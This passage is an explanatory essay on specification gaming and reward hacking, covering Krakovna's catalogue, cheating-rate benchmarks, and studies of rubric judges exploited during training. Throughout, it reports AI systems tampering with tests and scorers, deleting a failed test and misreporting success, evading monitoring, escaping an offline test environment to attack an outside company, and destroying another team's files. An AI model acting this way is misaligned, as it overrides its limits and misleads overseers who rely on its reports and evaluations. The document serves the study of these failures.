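If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ at each step, the added reward for a move is γΦ(new position) − Φ(old position). Designers have had this general remedy for this kind of mistake for decades, but it doesn't help when the reward for the final outcome is itself wrong, as it was for the flipped Lego block.

A second case, also from 1998, depends on a bug. Robert Feldt evolved programs to land aircraft in a simulator. Computers store many numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a number too big for that space can come out wrong, much as an old car's mileage counter rolls over from 99,999 to zero. One evolved program applied forces so large that the simulator calculated them as zero. The landing earned a perfect score, although the forces would presumably have torn a real aircraft apart.

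Krakovna and colleagues think bugs like this are relevant outside simulators too, because the real fault is a false assumption about the world in which the system acts. The designer of a traffic management system might assume, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a similar assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

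The third case is the hovering robot hand, which was trained with a reward model learned from people's judgements of short videos. A single camera gives little sense of depth, so a hand in front of a ball can look like a hand around it. The viewers' approval made the hovering more common.

The robot hand's failure differs from that of an agent that played the detective game Private Eye. The agent's reward model rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but didn't, and the list attributes the failure to that model. Krakovna and colleagues note that more human feedback can correct a reward model's mistakes. That would probably work for the detective agent, but with the robot hand, more feedback from people watching through the same camera would only have confirmed the error.

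Tampering with a measurement takes very little intelligence. GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and Westley Weimer described two of its failures in 2013. In one, GenProg had to fix a sorting program, and the test checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In the other, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the comparison found no difference. Only the second failure is reward tampering in the strict sense, because the sorting test worked as designed but was too weak. GenProg had no model of its evaluator and simply tried changes and kept those that passed.

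The fifth case concerns digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. A researcher wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system paused after every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" there, then went on copying outside it. The researcher randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms then evolved to randomise whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. They evolved a way around each correction, which is better evidence that the problem is hard to fix than a single funny failure would be.

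Only one of the 62 entries is about a system that writes prose. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model on human preferences. The model earned a score for text that people would like, minus a penalty for drifting too far from natural language. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which alone should have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the penalty's two reversals evidently cancelled out. Training therefore kept the model's language fluent while pushing it toward whatever people would like least, and it wrote obscene text.

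It is debatable whether that is gaming, because the broken code directly rewarded what the model did and the model found no loophole. A few other rows are even weaker examples. One describes an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, with a note that this may be an intended feature. Another describes computer-controlled characters in Elite Dangerous that acquired extremely powerful weapons, seemingly through a networking fault, but nothing in the entry suggests that any score rewarded them for it.

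### What 62 cases can prove

To show that gaming happens, a list needs only some sound cases, and this one has plenty even without the doubtful rows. Its sources vary. Most are papers, talks, videos and project reports, but a case about image labels that a program guessed from their location on a hard drive comes from a comment on the forum Hacker News, and one about a robot vacuum cleaner comes from a tweet. (The owner had penalised it for bumping into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on the back.)

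The range of methods in the list is more impressive than the number of cases, because it shows that gaming is not a defect of one algorithm. The list includes evolved circuits, agents trained by reinforcement learning, systems that plan with a learned model of the world, and Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that gained points by falsely listing itself as the author of valuable items. The number of cases also makes it harder to justify closing each loophole and moving on, even though any single one looks obvious in hindsight. There are 62 different loopholes, left by designers who were mostly trying to get an ordinary job done.

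The list cannot show how often specification gaming happens, because nobody submits the training runs that went as planned. If one laboratory saw gaming in one run out of ten and another saw it in one out of ten thousand, each might submit its best example, and the list would gain two entries. The list's growth also depends partly on how many people have heard of it. An update to *Specification gaming examples in AI* mentions that recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions.

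The list is also biased in the opposite direction, because people can report only the cases they notice. Of the 62 entries, 28 link to a picture or video, and a creature that topples over instead of running is easy to spot on a screen. A program that returned plausible but wrong figures could pass for a success. The list may therefore overstate how often systems game their objectives, because it favours good stories, or understate it, because it omits cases nobody noticed. The entries don't show which error is larger.

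The catalogues also depend on the curator's judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways to score well. They call the move desirable and the flip undesirable according to how well the specified goal captured what people wanted, and they say there is no objective way to draw the line. They add that an exploited loophole is a good sign to someone who only wants to know how good a learning algorithm is.

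Most of the systems on the list were small and played games or moved simulated bodies. A newer catalogue, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, collects complaints from public posts about the AI agents people use today. A language model labelled 217 of the 3,607 reports in the published part, or 6.0%, as reward hacking, and rated about 41% of all the reports as involving no real damage. The reports are unverified, and the selection problem remains, because the 6.0% is a share of complaints, and users whose agents did what they asked had little reason to post.

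### Counting the runs without gaming

A rate needs a fixed set of tasks and a record of every attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched on 1 December 2026, provides one for 20 models. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. These are some of the results:

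| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A list of anecdotes could not have revealed this spread, because a collector could have found a vivid example from every model in the table, including the one that cheats about once in 125 runs. Small differences between models are less reliable. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to its neighbours is uncertain. Some newer models cheat much less than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a much lower rate than Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models have much lower rates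 than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Krakovna and colleagues warned that better algorithms would find loopholes that weaker ones miss. These lower rates don't refute that warning, because developers also work to reduce cheating.

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. As Faisal describes it, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This case is closer to Amodei and colleagues' robot and vase than to the boat race, because the agent did free up the space and the harm fell on something that the instruction didn't mention. So the tracker's figures include careless damage like Turry's as well as tricks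 played on a score.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This protects the results but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a scenario is fair. According to Faisal, the company pays for these public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers.

How often a model games its specification depends on the task as well as the model. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a Palisade Research experiment that is as striking as the examples on Krakovna's list and also gives rates. Models were told to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. These rates show what the models did when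 cheating was the only way to win, so they are a poor guide to how the models would treat a task they could do honestly.

The same caution applies to METR's finding, quoted in MIRI's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models long tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found exploit rates as low as 0%. A catalogue cannot show such a rate because it lists only cases where gaming occurred.

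The same models can cheat at very different rates in different circumstances, so a cheating rate means little without a description of the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents learned that their team would accept any work that passed the visible tests. Of these agents, 33% cheated when the record of teammates' submissions was empty, and 94% cheated after they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

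### What counts as a case, and who spots it

Researchers also count differently. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. With the most basic prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Cheating therefore produced a pass in

41.5% − 26.1% = 15.4% of all runs,

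which is the same as

15.4 ÷ 41.5 = 37.1% of passes.

Kouremetis leads with the second figure and compares it with an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards institute, which found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. By that comparison, the gap is more than a hundredfold. If NIST's logs included failed attempts, 15.4% is the fairer number to compare, and the gap is still about fiftyfold. Different models may explain some of it, and so may closer inspection, since Kouremetis's study audited every run individually.

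The other common form of report gives no rate. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute announced that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests had cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. This is serious for anyone who uses such tests, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test may seem to have a skill it lacks. But "all five cheated" would be true whether each model cheated once in a thousand runs or every time, so it is only an existence claim, like those in Krakovna's list.

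Every rate also depends on somebody's ability to recognise cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the test files, and compared several detection methods against human review. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests, which the agents could not see, added very little. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable. The two findings are compatible if the errors occur in unclear cases. To avoid relying on such judgements, Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, though an agent might still find others.

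Benchmarks of this kind deliberately give agents opportunities to misbehave. To see how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Severe cases of misrepresenting success appeared in around 2% of sessions, or about 170, as did severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent that was updating a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete with a green tick. A user who read only the agent's final message might have counted that session as a success.

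## What happens when a model is trained to write for an automatic judge?

A program can often check whether an agent has finished a software job by running tests, but it can't check a thank-you note, a joke or a paragraph of medical advice that way. To train a model on such tasks, developers often have a judge mark its output against a rubric. This is the closest real counterpart to Turry's practice loop.

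Training proceeds in rounds. The model receives a prompt and writes several answers, and the judge marks each one. The three training experiments below all use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers to one prompt with each other:

advantage = (mark − average mark of the group) ÷ spread of marks in the group

If four notes score 4, 6, 6 and 8, the average is 6. The algorithm makes wording like the last note's more likely and wording like the first note's less likely. The middle two have no effect because their scores equal the average. The algorithm then moves on to the next prompt.

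Trick notes stayed at 1% of Robotica's drafts under best-of-n, but that rate can grow under reinforcement learning. With eight drafts per prompt, the chance that a group contains at least one trick note is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. A trick note gets the top mark in its group, and the update makes similar notes more common, so later groups are more likely to contain one.

### A model trained to be funny

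A small experiment from 2025 shows the loop in its simplest form. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote jokes, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored them. The *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, a reading list on Gwern Branwen's website, credits the experiment to someone called agg.

At first the judge only rated how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5. Qwen soon began repeating well-known jokes. That was a fair response, since an old joke can be funny and the judge wasn't told to check whether jokes were new.

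So agg wrote a longer rubric that also gave marks for originality. The scores rose, and Qwen's jokes became absurd. Qwen also began regularly adding a bonus joke at the end, which GPT-4.1 marked generously. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship tacked on got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. The top-scoring joke did not amuse agg much either, and agg decided that the rubric gave originality too much weight.

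In the third version, the judge had to give a single score for humour and consider originality. Scores rose again, though GPT-4.1 never gave more than 9 out of 10. Some high-scoring outputs were about people swindled by the devil, including one who got a timeshare in hell. agg suspected that the model had become repetitive, and resumed training from an earlier checkpoint. The eventual winning output had a talking cat, a laser pointer, mice that formed a union, and a portal to a realm of snacks. By then Qwen was aiming for absurdity with a touch of profundity, though this wasn't in any prompt. agg guessed that it had learned what GPT-4.1 rewards.

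This is one person's sense of humour against one model's, and nobody tested the jokes on an audience. But readers who tried to repair the judge found that its marks were unstable. One asked Claude to rate the winning joke and got 6 out of 10. The reader then asked again, adding that there would be many jokes, some good and some bad, and that Claude must be honest about each. This time Claude gave it a 3 and sensibly explained that the joke wasn't coherent. Another reader tried the same approach and still got 7.

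A third reader required all the humour to come in the last sentence, and a model wrote a joke about finding one's family history in a sourdough starter. The reader couldn't understand the joke. GPT-4o and Claude both rated it above the most popular joke on a large joke forum, so the problem was not limited to GPT-4.1.

### Judges that give nonsense high marks

A judge can have such weaknesses before anyone trains a model against it. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, March 2026) reported on tests by Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate each version's literary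 quality out of 10. He repeated the tests many times, on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

The models consistently gave the nonsense higher marks, even with reasoning switched on. They gave a high mark to one of the most extreme versions, which included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". A judge that scores the nonsense higher seems to be responding to literary vocabulary whether or not the sentence means anything, though a low mark for the plain version would be defensible because it is flat.

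Heilig found that adding nonsense to an argument could also shift a model's evaluation of it in either direction, so the effect was not limited to matters of taste. He had published a similar experiment the previous August, and afterwards he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had taught the chatbot to recognise them. If so, the fix worked only for those phrases, since the later models still failed on other nonsense.

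Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, agreed that this was a way to short-circuit a model's judgement, but doubted that people are very different. Shevlin argued that almost any form of intelligence will have blind spots and biases. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), in which 556 people and 13 AI models judged literary style, provides some evidence for this. Labels about who had written a passage swayed both groups, but swayed the models more.

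Shevlin's point is fair, but it doesn't make automatic judges any safer to train against. The robot hand learned to hover because human viewers approved of what they saw. A weakness for purple prose also matters more in a training judge than in an editor. The editor will accept some bad manuscripts, but the judge marks many thousands of drafts, and its marks change how the model writes. Shevlin also warned that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

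### A bias planted on purpose

Nobody could say when agg's jokes stopped getting better, because the only running measure of their quality was GPT-4.1's mark. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by planting a bias themselves. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges. One marks each answer against the rubric in the normal way, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other looks only for one chosen feature, and returns 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The model trains on the sum:

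training reward = clean score + α × bonus

In the main experiments α is 0.5, so an answer worth 0.6 that contains the feature earns 1.1, more than the 1.0 earned by a flawless answer without it. The researchers record the clean score separately so they can see the two scores diverge.

They planted four biases:

- Lexical: the second judge looks for particular words, such as "empower" in one run and a closing phrase like "feel free" in another.
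- Format: it looks for a fixed structure, such as an answer built in three labelled parts.
- Tone: it looks for blessings and warm, reassuring sign-offs.
- Self-praise: it looks for passages in which the answer commends itself, such as a postscript declaring that it meets every requirement.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, as the writer and used a larger Qwen model for both judges. They tested each bias on two sets of prompts, for a total of eight runs. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench consists of medical questions.

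Six of the eight runs showed hacking, with the training reward climbing while the clean score fell or stood still. To date the start, the researchers looked for the first step at which two things were true. The average gap between the two scores had to reach a threshold, and the feature had to appear in a certain share of the highest-scoring answers. A gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers contain the feature, because each one adds 0.5. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common result:

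| Prompts | Planted bias | Step at which hacking began | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

The tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench produced no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those settings for the model to discover, and that longer training would have changed the result, but they didn't train for longer to check. Both judges would have added half a point for the feature throughout, and this flaw did no visible harm because the model never discovered it.

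Why did some biases take so much longer to find? The paper's answer is that a model finds a feature sooner when it tends to accompany good work. It measures this over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the feature ÷ odds that a poor answer has it

A good answer here is one with a clean score above 0.5. On VerInstruct, the ratio was 1.09 for the lexical bias, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise. On HealthBench, it was 1.02 for tone, 0.91 for lexical and 0.57 for self-praise. In both cases, hacking began earlier for biases with higher ratios. A plausible explanation is that if good answers happen to contain the word "empower", training that rewards good answers also makes the word more common, and the bonus then drives its further spread.

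But six runs is a small sample, and the follow-up tests weaken the case for the rule. The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and reported that the pattern held. At both bonus sizes, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), so under the rule hacking should have begun sooner on VerInstruct. It began much later, at step 316 against 133 and step 262 against 70. These results hardly confirm the rule, though the two runs used different prompts, which may explain the mismatch.

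The repeats are more useful for checking whether the hacking happened only because a half-point bonus is unrealistically large. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, a smaller bonus delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. Hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5, and at step 133 with 0.3.

Once hacking began, the share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The format feature was an exception, and raising the bonus made almost no difference to how fast it spread. When Qwen3-4B was simply asked to produce each feature, it managed the lexical one every time, tone in 98.67% of attempts and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. The small model seems to have been limited by what it could write, and a more capable model might not be.

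### What the model lost

The researchers then tested the finished models on their own subjects, using IFBench, a test of instruction following, for those that had trained on VerInstruct. Higher scores are better:

| Judge during training | Instruction following | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Tone bias | no hacking | 43.2 |
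| Format bias | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Every hacked model did worse than the one trained with the clean judge. On instruction following, all three also did worse than the model had before training. On the medical test, the models trained with the lexical or tone bias still ended slightly above their starting point, but they lost most of the improvement that clean training would have brought. Self-praise was the last bias the model found and by far the most damaging. It lowered scores by 8.0 points on one test and 6.7 on the other, compared with the untrained model.

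Another test, Arena-Hard, did not detect some of this. It is a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The VerInstruct model with the self-praise habit scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the cleanly trained model and 10.3 for the untrained one. The paper suggests that the language model doing the comparing shares some of the planted preferences. A developer who used Arena-Hard as a held-out measure would have picked the model that had become worst at following instructions.

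These findings depend on the clean judge being a fair measure of quality. Two of the researchers checked it by marking answers from 24 training steps themselves, and their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That is close enough for the purpose, though the sample was small and the two researchers had designed the study.

### Weak judges and strong ones

Real judges have faults that nobody planted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far training exploits them. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric with weighted criteria, and the judge decided for each criterion whether the answer met it:

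reward = total weight of the criteria judged met ÷ total weight of all criteria

The researchers trained with two judges, GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and considerably more expensive to run. They checked both against a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On ordinary answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of each.

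Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then asked how much of this apparent progress the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the model gained new credits with a total weight of 20, and the whole panel rejected credits making up 8 of that weight, the rate of false credits would be 40%. The true rate is probably higher, because a credit counts as false only when every panel member rejects it.

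With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones.

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about one criterion in ten on ordinary medical answers. Even at the first check, 39% of the progress it credited was false. Training favours whatever the judge overrates, so a judge's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

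Part of the rise may have come from genuine improvements running out, which would increase the share of credits that were false even if false credits came no faster than before. But the writing also got worse by an outside measure, HealthBench. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked there at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while its training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the last check, when it reached 0.316.

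A larger writer made little difference. When the writer had 14 billion or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the rate on medical questions again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences between runs could be due to chance.

### Three ways to misread a rubric

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the explanations from both sides in each case, had it describe what had gone wrong, and grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here are for a rubric that Robotica might write:

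- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%). The rubric asks for a note that thanks the customer and names the product. The note thanks the customer and the judge marks the criterion as met.
- Treating something unstated as stated (34.6%). The rubric asks for an apology for a late delivery. The note says that the company is working to speed up its deliveries, and the judge infers an apology.
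- Loose matching (29.4%). The rubric asks the note to mention the two-year guarantee. The note says something about quality, which is near enough for the judge.

The judge's most common error was to accept an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Its instructions already told it to answer false if any part of a criterion was unmet, so their wording was not the problem, or at least fixing it wasn't enough.

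The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of faults was almost the same for both. The mix also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these faults reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics. The evidence fits that conclusion, but a language model wrote the descriptions from which the categories came, and its habits of description may have made the judges look more alike.

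### When the rubric is at fault

A better judge solves only part of the problem. The researchers had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

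The content of the rubrics seems to explain most of this. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 questions and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to things it should avoid or get right. It is much harder to list every way an answer can be padded, misleading or slightly wrong than to list what a good answer includes.

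A small example shows the incentive. Suppose a rubric for customer notes gives 4 points for thanking the customer, 3 for naming the product, 2 for giving a delivery date and 1 for stating nothing false. A writer who doesn't know the delivery date can leave it out:

reward = (4 + 3 + 0 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8

or make one up:

reward = (4 + 3 + 2 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.9

Even a perfect judge would give the invented date the higher mark. The trained medical model moved in this direction, meeting 42.5% of the criteria for including things, up from 27.6%, while its success rate on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and made more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation because they didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the harm went away.

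The result resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of an incomplete objective, except that here the rubric mentioned accuracy but gave it too little weight. Judge quality still mattered a good deal. The judges without rubrics rated overall quality on medical questions 2.26 points lower after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. On scientific questions, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. But those judges did not prefer the trained model overall in any of the four runs.

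### From medical answers to prose

Rubrics for medical and scientific answers can check facts, such as whether a dose is right, and a panel of strong models can usually judge these. A story or a friendly note has fewer facts to check, so a judge that accepts loose matches on facts will probably be at least as loose about whether an ending is moving. Rubrics for prose may also be more skewed toward features to include, because a vivid opening or some dialogue is easy to ask for, while the faults that ruin prose, like false notes and padding, are hard to list. In one respect the medical results may overstate the harm to expect in stories, because much of that harm was excess length, and a long story is not a failure in the way that a long answer to a simple medical question is.

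CHERRL provides some direct evidence from WritingBench, a benchmark for many kinds of writing. The untrained model scored 4.5. Training on VerInstruct with the clean judge left it at 4.4, while the three hacked models fell to between 3.9 and 4.0. So a habit such as repeating "empower", which the model picked up while learning to follow instructions, came with worse writing in general. The results were less clear for the models trained on HealthBench. Clean training lowered the score to 4.1, the lexical and tone biases lowered it by only another 0.1, and self-praise brought it down to 3.3. Most of the loss in the lexical and tone runs therefore came from training a small model on medical answers rather than from the bias.

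Automatic judges also mark WritingBench, but the check that worked in medicine may not work for literary writing. Mahmoud and colleagues exposed the medical rubric's faults by removing it and asking strong models for their overall opinion. Heilig asked for an overall opinion of literary writing, and GPT-5.4 still gave the nonsense higher marks.

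## What happens when a model's writing is fed back to it?

Heilig only collected marks, so the high marks GPT-5.4 gave to nonsense did no further harm. In many systems, the marks and comments go back to a model, which uses them to write something new. That text may then be fed back as a draft in the same conversation, as an instruction stored for later tasks, or as training data. An error in a conversation usually disappears when the conversation ends, but an error in training data can remain after the model that made it is retired.

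### Revising a draft in one conversation

In self-refinement, a model repeatedly revises its output using feedback from a model, often itself. This involves no training, so the model's parameters don't change. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward hacking could still occur.

The researchers started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model played both judge and author, with different instructions for each role. The judge marked each essay out of 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, added an overall mark, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this for five rounds. The researchers ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. As a held-out measure, they hired 23 people with a background in the humanities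 to mark the essays with the same rubric. Three people marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same chain of revisions.

GPT-3.5 and the human markers gave the original essays similar marks. As the rounds went on, GPT-3.5's marks rose well above the human ones, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. The exception was grammar, where both sets of marks kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human markers saw either no improvement after the first rewrite or a decline towards the end.

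To check whether GPT-3.5 was just a poor judge of essays, Pan and colleagues gave the same model the same rubric but showed it each essay without the conversation that had produced it. Its marks stayed close to the human ones, so it could judge the essays reasonably well when that conversation was left out.

The researchers also let each role see either one or three earlier rounds of the conversation. When author and judge saw the same rounds, the judge's marks diverged from the human marks, and the gap was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When one role saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The gap therefore seemed to depend more on whether the roles saw the same rounds than on how many they saw.

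Pan and colleagues suspect that the two roles come to misread the rubric in the same way. As the conversation grows, the instructions that tell one copy to write and the other to judge become a smaller part of what each copy reads. The author would then write to fit the misreading, and the judge would approve because it shares that misreading. A simpler explanation is that the judge may give credit when its own advice is followed, but this should also have inflated the marks when the judge saw more rounds than the author, and the gap was not significant in that case. The evidence for either explanation is thin because each arrangement had only 23 essays, too small a sample to reliably detect a gap.

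GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its marks were too high in the middle rounds, but the human marks also rose later. Both models are now several generations old.

### Do newer models do the same?

Later studies are hard to compare directly because they changed the design. Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025), in *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, had three models from 2024 revise documents in ten steps of five edits each, while people rated the results. GPT-4o made small changes, and its ratings rose steadily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out its edits more accurately than the others but inserted far more text, and people liked its documents least. All three models mostly proposed additions, whereas human editors often proposed cutting or rewriting. The models were also poor at predicting which of their own suggestions people would approve. They were not revising to raise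 a score, so the weaker results were not reward hacking. The researchers also chose each batch of edits to differ as much as possible from earlier ones, which may have let in some bad ideas.

Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven current models each build a data science project, including a short paper, and revise it twice in response to marks and comments from a grader. Every model served as both writer and grader. The average mark rose from 59% to 76%, and at least part of the rise was real. When models other than the writer marked the final versions, projects revised with feedback averaged 73%, compared with 65% for projects the writer had revised twice without feedback.

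Models marked their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other graders did, but two of the seven models account for nearly all of that difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked itself 37 points higher than others did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 23 points higher. Claude Opus 5.5 marked itself 7 points lower, and GPT-6 Sol 3 points lower. These figures don't isolate favouritism, because Haiku and Gemini gave everyone high marks.

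This is encouraging for the strongest models, with two reservations. First, Alexander's writers started a new session each round and received only their files, the grader's comments and a report on whether the code had run, so they lacked the shared conversation that seemed to cause the trouble in 2024. Second, the independent graders were also language models, and graders that agree with each other can all miss the same fault. When Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, only one, replacing real data with simulated data, lowered the marks substantially.

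A separate judge and an outside measure can also disagree for harmless reasons. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026), a small model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the notes and sent them back for repair. Over up to five rounds, the share that passed rose from 26.8% to 83.2%. Meanwhile, the notes' overlap in wording with reference notes, which the checker never saw, fell from 0.536 to 0.502 on a scale from 0 to 1.

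That looks like the essay result, but only 32.4% of the reference notes would have passed the same checks, mostly because they left out facts that the rubric required. The revised notes probably moved away from the reference notes partly by becoming more complete, and the number of serious invented claims fell from 26 to 6. Unlike a judge of a personal essay, the checker had the original conversation to compare each note with.

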